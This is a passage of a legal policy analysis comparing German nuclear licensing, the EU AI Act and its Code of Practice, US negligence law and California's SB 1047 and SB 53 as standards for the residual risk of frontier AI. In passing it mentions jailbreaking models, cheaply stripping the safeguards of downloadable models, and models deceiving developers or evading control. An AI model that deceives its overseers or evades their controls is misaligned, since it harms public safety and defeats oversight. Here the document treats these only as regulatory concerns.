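The court also held that the strictest formula, which applies to German nuclear licences, looks to the latest scientific knowledge whether or not engineers can yet put it into practice. If science shows that a reactor needs a precaution that nobody can build, the applicant has not taken the necessary precautions and the authority must refuse the licence. British inspectors of hazardous industries were instead told to treat a risk as ALARP once nobody could identify a further reasonable measure, so the lack of a technical solution satisfies the British duty.

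In Kalkar, the court allowed a licence only if experts could regard damage to life and health as "practically ruled out", as the German environment ministry's (BMUV's) page *Constitution and Laws* translates it. This standard does not demand zero risk, because the court regarded any uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason" as a limit of human knowledge that all citizens have to bear. The court set no numerical limit and left the executive to decide which risks were acceptable, but it held that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be.

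Marburger doubted that anyone could apply this standard as written. Engineers can improve almost any safety system with unlimited money, and even a very unlikely accident remains possible, so a duty limited only by human knowledge would have no end. He also pointed out that a legal danger differs from an acceptable risk only in degree. Deciding whether the boundary lies at a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million per plant requires a value judgement.

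Marburger's solution was to ignore cost where the danger is clear and to consider it in the grey area. There, a company could stop adding safeguards once the probability of harm was low enough and the expense of adding more was out of proportion to the gain. Read this way, the German formula resembles the British regions of risk, except that the upper limit is a condition of the licence instead of a regulator's policy. He also wanted the law to count the dangers of doing without a technology, such as a shortage of energy.

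The formula stopped few reactors in court. According to *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013), most lawsuits against nuclear plants failed, and higher courts normally reversed the lower courts that quashed licences. A court in Freiburg ruled that a planned reactor at Wyhl needed a concrete shell around its pressure vessel, in case the vessel burst, but the Federal Administrative Court rejected this in 1985 as an exaggerated safety requirement. A rare successful lawsuit concerned the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, where the authorities had disregarded earthquake risks, but the plant was already running by then. Its operator threatened to claim compensation, and the state settled by letting it transfer the lost electricity production to its other plants.

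The permits for Kalkar survived litigation too. The reactor never ran, because the state government had turned against plutonium technology and refused the operating licence. Winter is not a neutral observer, having acted as counsel in nuclear cases. Some of the lawsuits may also have failed because the plants were safe enough. But the record suggests that the strict formula worked mainly by giving the authorities grounds to refuse a licence, and that judges seldom forced them to refuse one.

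### Standards that stop at what is feasible

Most standards outside nuclear law require no more than the methods a company can already obtain. EU law on industrial emissions requires "best available techniques" and defines available techniques as those that an industry can introduce "under economically and technically viable conditions", taking costs and advantages into account. If the best available filter still lets out a harmful amount of a pollutant, the definition does not require the operator to close the plant.

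EU data protection law requires companies to take account of the state of the art, the cost of implementation and the level of risk. Schmitz treats the state of the art as objective, so it does not vary with a company's budget. A court considers cost afterwards, when it asks whether a measure is proportionate.

The benchmark can fall even lower when it is applied. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, advises operators of critical infrastructure that they can identify the state of the art from existing standards or from models that others have tested successfully in practice. This is close to the lowest German formula, although the operators' legal duty refers to the middle one.

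### Article 9 and the argument about reasonableness

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Providers must also add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and the residual risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". That wording does not specify who judges, but for most high-risk uses providers assess their own compliance, so they make the first judgement. A frontier developer has these duties only if it supplies a high-risk system itself.

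The Commission's original proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can nearly always do more, so a literal reading would require it to keep spending for smaller and smaller gains. They supported European Parliament amendments that added reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations to the judgement. They also wanted guidance from regulators and a larger role for the people affected, since deciding which risks are acceptable involves values as well as engineering.

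Legislators accepted only part of this. They changed "as far as possible" to "as far as technically feasible", which some scholars read as a relaxation. But Article 9(5) mentions neither cost nor reasonableness, so on its wording an effective safeguard is compulsory even if it is expensive. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a later analysis of the enacted text, continues the argument by proposing controls proportionate to different risk scenarios.

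The same article does refer to reasonableness earlier, in Article 9(3), which limits the risks it covers to those that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that cannot reasonably be reduced in these ways from the whole duty, including the requirement that the residual risk be acceptable. This would reverse Kalkar, because providers would not have to answer for the least controllable dangers. A court might avoid that result by relying on the Act's aim of protecting health and safety.

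### Article 55 and its Code of Practice

Frontier models fall mainly under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the article's four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. The article requires evaluation methods to reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify how far the developer must reduce the risks.

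The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support and that Meta refused to sign. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate. CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

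The Code's glossary defines three levels of safety method:

- "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time.
- "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.
- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the method is best practice, state of the art or something newer.

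Best practice therefore resembles the accepted rules of technology, except that it reflects what a few AI companies do rather than a whole profession. The Code's "state of the art" extends further into research than the middle German formula. According to the Code's preamble, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

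The state-of-the-art standard mostly applies to how companies measure risk. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, to model and estimate risks, and to check whether safeguards work. The safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. A developer could therefore find a serious danger using the best available tests and still have to work out for itself how strong its safeguards should be.

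### A limit that the developer writes

The Code sets an upper limit on risk. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or recalling the model, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development as well as release, so it makes clear that a signatory can be required to hold a model back, which ALARP leaves unclear.

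Measure 4.1 leaves the developer to decide what "acceptable" means. The developer must define measurable tiers for each main risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this ensures that the risk is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability or number of deaths.

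This is an outcome duty, but the duty-holder sets the threshold. If a signatory releases a model that exceeds its own limit, it breaches the Code however hard it tried to make the model safe. But a signatory with a laxer limit could release the same model and comply, unless the regulator rejected its justification. Kalkar also left the acceptable level of risk undefined, but there the licensing authority, not the applicant, set it.

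CSET sees value in making developers commit to criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. But Measure 1.3 lets a signatory update its safety framework, including the criteria, so a developer could still loosen a threshold before a difficult release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would see the change, because the developer must record how and why it changed the framework and send the office the new version within five business days.

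The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of testing and for users who get around the safeguards. The developer chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate", and reports the details to the AI Office. If the limit is a level of capability, a larger margin means stopping further below it. So the margin can correct for optimistic tests, but not for a limit that was set too high.

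Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, and the glossary excludes anyone who is financially dependent on the developer or under its control. A developer that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator may go without one. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the gap in its report. The duty to obtain an outside test thus becomes a duty to search for an evaluator. This exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but developers partly control how attractive the work is through the pay and time they offer, which the Code only requires to be adequate.

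### When the regulated companies are the benchmark

A benchmark based on professional practice works best when the profession is large and independent of any one company. If none of the few frontier developers runs an expensive test, the test is not best practice under the Code, because they do not accept it as such. Industry custom raises a similar problem in negligence law.

The Code's definition of state of the art guards against this to some extent, because it includes research that no company has adopted. If a university group showed that a new test finds dangers the industry misses, developers could not ignore the result merely because none of them used the test. But developers do much of the relevant research themselves, and a regulator cannot require a method it does not know about. A developer that publishes a better safeguard gains a reputation for safety, but it may also raise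 the standard for itself and its competitors, and so take on a duty to keep using the safeguard. The Code's preamble encourages developers to share methods and advance the state of the art, but does not oblige them to publish their findings.

Two other provisions use models already released as a baseline. A developer may treat a model that was on the market before the Code's publication as a "safe reference model" if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that is no more capable or dangerous than the reference model does not need outside evaluators. The security commitment also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are available for download, because stealing a weaker model poses little marginal risk when a stronger one is free. One company's decision to publish its parameters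 can therefore reduce the security duties of all the others.

Under German cybersecurity law, the regulator helps set the benchmark. Operators of critical infrastructure and their associations propose standards for their own sectors, and the national authority decides whether to approve them. Schmitz is sceptical even of this arrangement, because outsiders may not learn the criteria the associations used, and associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already do. Signatories to the Code need no approval for their methods, but they must be able to justify choosing a best practice or state-of-the-art method if the AI Office asks. This check therefore depends on the office knowing what to ask about.

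The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit for reducing outside scrutiny. Independent researchers may therefore not know which safeguards a developer has used, or how they compare with the best available.

### What the Commission can enforce

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it took effect a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

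These powers let the regulator reject a developer's own limit, but it may have little time to do so before release. A signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and give the AI Office access within five business days, so the office might first see the limits about a week before release. The full report on the model is due by release, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. Developers do not need a licence to release a model. A recall can stop a company from offering a model through its own service, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

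Effort also matters when the Commission decides on a fine, because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. French courts applied a similar test to an employer's "inexcusable fault".

The main proposal to amend the Act, which the Commission made in November 2025, would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 9, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It would not change the content of Article 55.

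### The test case under Kalkar and under the Code

If a frontier AI law copied the Kalkar formula and required a licence before training and again before release, the developer in the test case should be refused one. It has applied every known safeguard and still expects a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people. That is 1,000 times higher than the highest of the three probabilities Marburger mentioned for a nuclear plant, and the court required lower probabilities for worse accidents. The lack of any further safeguard would not help the developer. The uncertainty of its estimate would not help either, since even 1 in 1,000 is far from "practically ruled out".

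Although the Federal Administrative Court rejected the concrete shell in its 1985 Wyhl judgment, it held that authorities must also consider possible harms whose causes science can neither confirm nor exclude. That holding would weaken an argument by the developer that its staff's estimate is a guess and that only tested science counts. The same rule would also make it hard to license much safer models, because nobody can yet show that a catastrophe from an advanced model is practically impossible. A government that adopted the formula would have to accept long delays or, more probably, let its licensing authority interpret "practically ruled out" generously.

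Under the Code, the outcome depends first on the developer's own framework. If the framework sets a limit on estimated risk and 1 in 100 exceeds it, the developer must stop. But the framework could instead define its tiers by capability alone and treat the highest tier as acceptable once certain safeguards are in place. The developer has applied all of these safeguards, so it could determine that the risk is acceptable and proceed.

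The developer would still have to justify that decision to the AI Office and report its estimate of the risk. The Code accepts qualitative estimates, and one of its examples is a matrix entry combining "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Many people would call a 1 in 100 chance unlikely, so the report could follow the suggested format without showing that the staff expected 10,000 deaths a year. An official might not learn this without asking for the number, which would give them strong grounds to reject the justification and demand that the developer withhold or withdraw the model.

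## Reasonable care

The EU's Code of Practice measures frontier developers against the best methods available. In the United States, the main benchmark is reasonable care, the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It comes from negligence, a part of tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default mechanism for governing frontier AI and notes that the most prominent American AI bills relied on negligence.

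Courts can apply the standard of reasonable care without a regulator or technical code. But they usually apply it only after someone has suffered harm, which is a serious weakness when the harm could be catastrophic. In 2024 California's legislature tried to apply the standard earlier through a bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but its successive drafts show, clause by clause, how safety outcomes became duties of effort.

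### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this breach caused them harm. A developer therefore owes no damages for negligence if it takes absurd risks but hurts nobody, or if its model kills thousands of people despite reasonable care. The duty of care is an ordinary duty of means in Colson's sense, without the reversed burden of proof that makes the British duty stricter.

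Developers would probably have to meet an expert's standard. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes asking what a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert in the field, would do. Under this proposal, the strength of the safeguards, the provision for human oversight and the choice of training constraints would be evidence of whether the developer took enough care.

Causation is harder. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the breach, and whether it was a foreseeable result. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the foreseeability test fails for AI agents, because the user and the developer may both be unable to foresee the specific way harm comes about. It accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty, but not that it can divide fault between user and developer. Instead, it proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which defines the developer's duty using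 the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning and relies on interaction logs as the main evidence.

The problem may be smaller for the catastrophes that worry regulators. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a 1949 American case in which a burning rat caused an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the danger of fire was foreseeable, so the odd sequence of events did not reduce the liability. On this reasoning, a developer that knows its model behaves erratically cannot escape liability by showing that nobody predicted the particular accident. Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks that name biological weapons and other dangers, so they would struggle to argue that those dangers were unforeseeable.

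A developer's private records can also be used against it. *Operational Agency* notes that courts in product liability cases admit internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what a company knew or could foresee. A developer that honestly estimates its risk creates evidence for future claimants, while one that makes no estimate can claim it did not foresee the harm. Negligence law may therefore discourage developers from assessing their risks unless another law requires it.

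Developers have a further defence when a criminal misuses a model, because a deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to raise this defence when users jailbreak a model, that is, trick it into ignoring its safeguards. It would allow the defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could benefit from its own weak safeguards. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

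### Hand's formula

The best-known account of breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later invented an excuse for his absence. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

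He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a factory's storage tank has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. An alarm that would reliably prevent the leak is compulsory if it costs $8,000 a year, but not if it costs $30,000. If the alarm would prevent only half of the leaks, it would reduce the expected loss by only $5,000 a year, so even the $8,000 alarm would be optional.

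Under the British test of gross disproportion, with a factor of 10, the owner would have to buy the fully reliable alarm at any price up to $100,000. Hand's formula has no such factor, so the developer in the test case would have to adopt a safeguard that halved the risk only if it cost no more than £10 billion a year, compared with £100 billion under ALARP. Both tests depend equally on a probability estimate that nobody can check.

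Hand offered the formula as an illustration and put no numbers into it. He held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes, scholars still dispute whether the formula defines negligence. But it does show that under negligence law a company may knowingly leave a risk in place when removing it would cost more than it saves.

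### When a whole industry is careless

Fifteen years earlier, Hand (1932) had decided *The T. J. Hooper*, a case about radios. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Several other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after one master received a weather report and three more followed him in. The crews of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* had their own radio sets, but these did not work. The owner neither supplied nor supervised the sets, and only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios. Hand still held the tugs liable, because they would have received the forecast with working sets.

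In the most famous passage of *The T.J. Hooper*, included in Whitney's teaching extract from the judgment, Hand accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common prudence. But he refused to let an industry set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

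Kierans and colleagues cite the case for the rule that common practice cannot override reasonable practice. The case was easier to decide than that rule suggests, because some tugs had radios and others did not, and Hand found no general custom either way. He also stressed that a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable and already on sale.

Applied to frontier AI, the decision would expose a developer to liability for skipping a cheap and effective test that one competitor already ran, whereas HSE would enforce the test only after evaluating it. A court could also fault every developer if experts showed that all had ignored an available safeguard. The ruling helps much less where the safeguard is expensive or unproven, and not at all where no safeguard exists.

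Custom still matters as evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, could carry weight in court. Such standards can help either side. A developer that follows them, for example, can use its compliance as a defence. Kierans and colleagues also report research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of governance can significantly reduce liability. These records may reflect real precautions, but a company could come to value them mainly for their effect on a court.

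### Careful driving and unnecessary journeys

Suppose a motorist takes every reasonable precaution, and each journey still causes an average of $10 of harm to other people. Under negligence, the motorist pays for none of that harm, so they will make a journey worth only $5 to them. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence controls how carefully people carry out an activity but hardly affects how much of it they do. Strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, would stop the $5 journey.

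A frontier developer's "journeys" include how many models it trains, how capable it makes them and how widely it releases them. If it takes reasonable care with each of ten models, it pays nothing for the residual risk of any of them. The test case concerns the risk that remains after every safeguard, which is part of the risk that the public bears under negligence.

In principle, a court could count not training a model as a precaution, as on the strictest reading of ALARP, and so treat the decision to train as a breach. Courts rarely reason this way about ordinary activities, because they would have to judge what each activity is worth to the person doing it. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* comes close to this reasoning when it concludes that deploying a model with known erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, to be taken only with reasonable precautions, "if at all". But that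 argument concerns deployment, and the case for a breach at the training stage is weaker unless the danger arises there. Kierans and colleagues think it can, because during training a model may become able to deceive or to evade safety measures. They want audits and monitoring from the earliest stages of development.

How a developer releases a model is easier to fault than its decision to build it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) discusses developers that let anyone download a model's parameters. At that time, a determined user could strip the safeguards from the leading downloadable models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model this way. The claimant would only have to argue that the developer should have offered the model solely through its own service.

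### Why damages work poorly for catastrophes

Damages encourage care only as far as the company can pay them. At £2 million per death, an accident that killed a million people would cost £2 trillion. If the developer were worth £500 billion, its owners could lose no more than that. A safeguard that halved the 1 in 100 yearly risk would save the public £10 billion a year in expected losses, but the owners only £2.5 billion. The law would require a safeguard costing £5 billion, yet a company that considered only its owners' expected losses would omit it.

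Insurance could narrow this gap, since an insurer can pay claims that the company cannot and may require precautions in return. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are excluding more AI risks from their policies as losses mount, and it treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) distinguishes catastrophes that insurers could cover from those that are strictly uninsurable.

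The United States faced this difficulty with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims receive compensation quickly but does not limit the damage, so losses above it have no guaranteed source of payment.

Negligence claims may also fail after the most serious harms. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker consulted, or whether it helped. An accident could disable the courts or kill most of the potential claimants. For harms on this scale, someone must be able to enforce the duty of care before the harm occurs.

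### SB 1047 from "assurance" to "care"

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have given that role to California's Attorney General. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training, then assess the model and add safeguards before release.

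An early draft exempted a developer from most of these duties if it could reasonably rule out, before training, that the model would have a hazardous capability. The trade group Chamber of Progress, in its April letter *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), called this effectively impossible because nobody can fully know a model's abilities before training it. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

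The California Chamber of Commerce described a catch-22 in which developers could not train a model until they had tested it and could not test it until they had trained it. This overstated the problem, because the exemption was optional and developers could still train a model without it by meeting the bill's other requirements. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist. The committee's amendments removed the exemption.

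The June text still required each protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to TIME, opposition to the bill centred on this kind of assurance. Brookings reports that critics said the bill made developers "prove" or "guarantee" safety, and that a group of Caltech researchers called the necessary confidence "virtually impossible". But the bill already defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

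A letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats, made a better objection, that the standardised evaluations a developer would need to confirm with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm did not exist. The bill did not require certainty, but a developer without reliable tests may be unable to offer even moderate assurance. Supporters could reply that such a developer should not release its model. The underlying disagreement was about who should bear the uncertainty, and the June text placed it on the developer.

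In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gives two main reasons in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers could not foresee every harm because models can behave in unexpected ways, and reasonable care was already the most common standard in tort law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill in *Guide to SB 1047* but called the new wording "a more relaxed standard". He credits Anthropic with many of the August amendments. Brookings expected the change to reduce rigour in safety and increase legal certainty.

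The table compares the committee's June text with the version both houses passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must provide reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
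| Tests | Must be sufficient to provide reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Must take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model poses an unreasonable risk |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |

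The change to the testing rule shows most clearly how a required outcome became a duty of effort. A developer that ran the best available tests and was left with serious doubt would have failed the June requirement, but it would have met the testing duty in the final text because it had tested with care. French judges made a comparable change in the Air France case but kept the old wording, whereas California's legislators changed the wording and a sponsor published the reasons.

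The concession did not satisfy opponents. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), written after the change, trade groups quoted eight members of Congress who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". Their underlying objection was to holding developers responsible for what users do, which a duty of care still did.

The final text also listed four factors for judging reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed its model's risks. In *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that the standard would make copying other developers the safest way to avoid liability,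 so safety practices would stop changing.

*The T.J. Hooper* weakens this argument, since tug owners who followed the majority still lost. The bill also counted it in a developer's favour if its protocol was better than those of other developers. But Chilson's point has some force for a developer that wants to replace a familiar safeguard with an untested one, because its lawyers would have to explain the change if the new method failed.

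### The ban that survived

The release ban in the last row of the table is separate from the duties of care, and it remained in the final text as section 22603(c). Under its wording, a developer that had taken every precaution still could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, the narrower bill that followed in 2025, likewise describes SB 1047 as a bill that would have prohibited releasing or using such models.

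The committee had made the ban firmer in June. An earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The committee's analysts worried that this might only require a developer to try its best not to release the model, so the committee changed the clause to a plain prohibition. At that point, legislators were turning a duty of effort into an outcome duty.

Later changes narrowed the ban by replacing "can" with "will" and adding "materially", but widened the range of uses it covered. The June version covered only commercial or public use, while the final version covered any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A developer would therefore have breached the ban by using a dangerous model for its own research, even if no customer ever had access to it.

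The weakness of the ban was the word "unreasonable". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives a court little guidance. A developer could argue, in the spirit of Hand's formula, that a risk becomes reasonable once further precautions would cost more than they save. If a court agreed, the ban would add little to the duty of care. The bill's wording is a good reason to reject this argument, because the ban does not mention care and the four factors apply only to care. The more natural reading is that SB 1047 set an upper limit on risk without giving a number.

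The bill also let developers argue from marginal risk, because it covered only harms that the model caused or materially enabled. Calvin explains that a developer would not be responsible if an attacker could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but it did not count other covered models as "elsewhere". So a developer could not rely on that exclusion merely because a rival's covered model gave the same instructions.

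Enforcement was weaker than the ban. After the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties from a developer for breaching its safety duties only if the breach caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, though the state could also seek damages.

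Brookings concluded that the Attorney General could no longer sue before a critical harm was imminent. But the final text lists injunctions, or court orders to stop or change conduct, separately and without that condition. Calvin notes that California law already reserves injunctions for conduct that threatens irreparable injury, a high but reachable bar.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, though smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not give the release ban or the standard of care as his reason for the veto, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The August conversion had softened the duties around the release ban but left the ban in place until the veto removed it.

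### The test case under negligence and SB 1047

Under ordinary negligence, nobody could claim damages from the developer in the test case until an accident happened. Claimants would then have to identify something the developer should have done differently. *The T.J. Hooper* would not help them, because the developer had already adopted every known safeguard, so they would have to argue that the release itself was the breach.

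Hand's formula supports that argument. The expected loss is £20 billion a year, so releasing the model would be negligent if withholding it cost less than that. As under ALARP, the result would depend largely on whether the court counted the benefits to customers as well as the developer's own profits. The developer could hardly deny that the accident was foreseeable, since its staff had written down its probability. Even if the claimants won, the company could pay only a fraction of what it owed them.

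The final text of SB 1047 would have treated the same developer more strictly. The developer could train and evaluate the model if it had taken reasonable care to avoid producing one this dangerous, but it could not release the model or use it in its business. This is because it is hard to imagine a reasonable person accepting 10,000 expected deaths a year for the sake of one company's product. The developer's perfect record of safeguards would not be a defence to the ban, and the result would be the same even if the true probability were 1 in 1,000.

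The Attorney General might still learn of the danger too late. The developer had up to 30 days after the model's first release or use to submit a signed assessment of the critical harms it could cause and the risk that the protocol would not prevent them. An earlier warning could come from the published protocol or from an employee, whom the bill protected from retaliation. The state would then have to persuade a judge that a 1 in 100 yearly risk threatened irreparable injury, and it seems likely to succeed given the scale of the harm. It is less clear whether the risk would also be "imminent" enough for a penalty.

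The missing number would matter more for a safer model. If the staff estimated the risk at 1 in a million a year, the expected toll would be one death a year, fewer than many ordinary industries cause, but the accident, if it happened, would still kill a million people. A German court applying Kalkar would ask whether experts could regard that accident as practically ruled out, whereas a Californian judge would have had only the word "unreasonable" as a guide.

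## Duties to write, publish and follow one's own safety plan

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It requires the largest frontier developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it, but omits SB 1047's release ban and duty of reasonable care. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, calls this a "very light-touch approach".

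### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally.

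By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

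"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. New York uses the same definition. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Borgia points out that "foreseeable" and "material" let companies leave out risks that they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

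Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the largest developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so a company can publish a false claim about its safety without breaking the law if it believed the claim on reasonable grounds. Legislators added this exemption late, in response to opponents.

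They also narrowed the duty to report incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model generally counts only if it kills or injures someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

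Only the Attorney General can sue over these duties, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed $10 million. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

### No required level of safety

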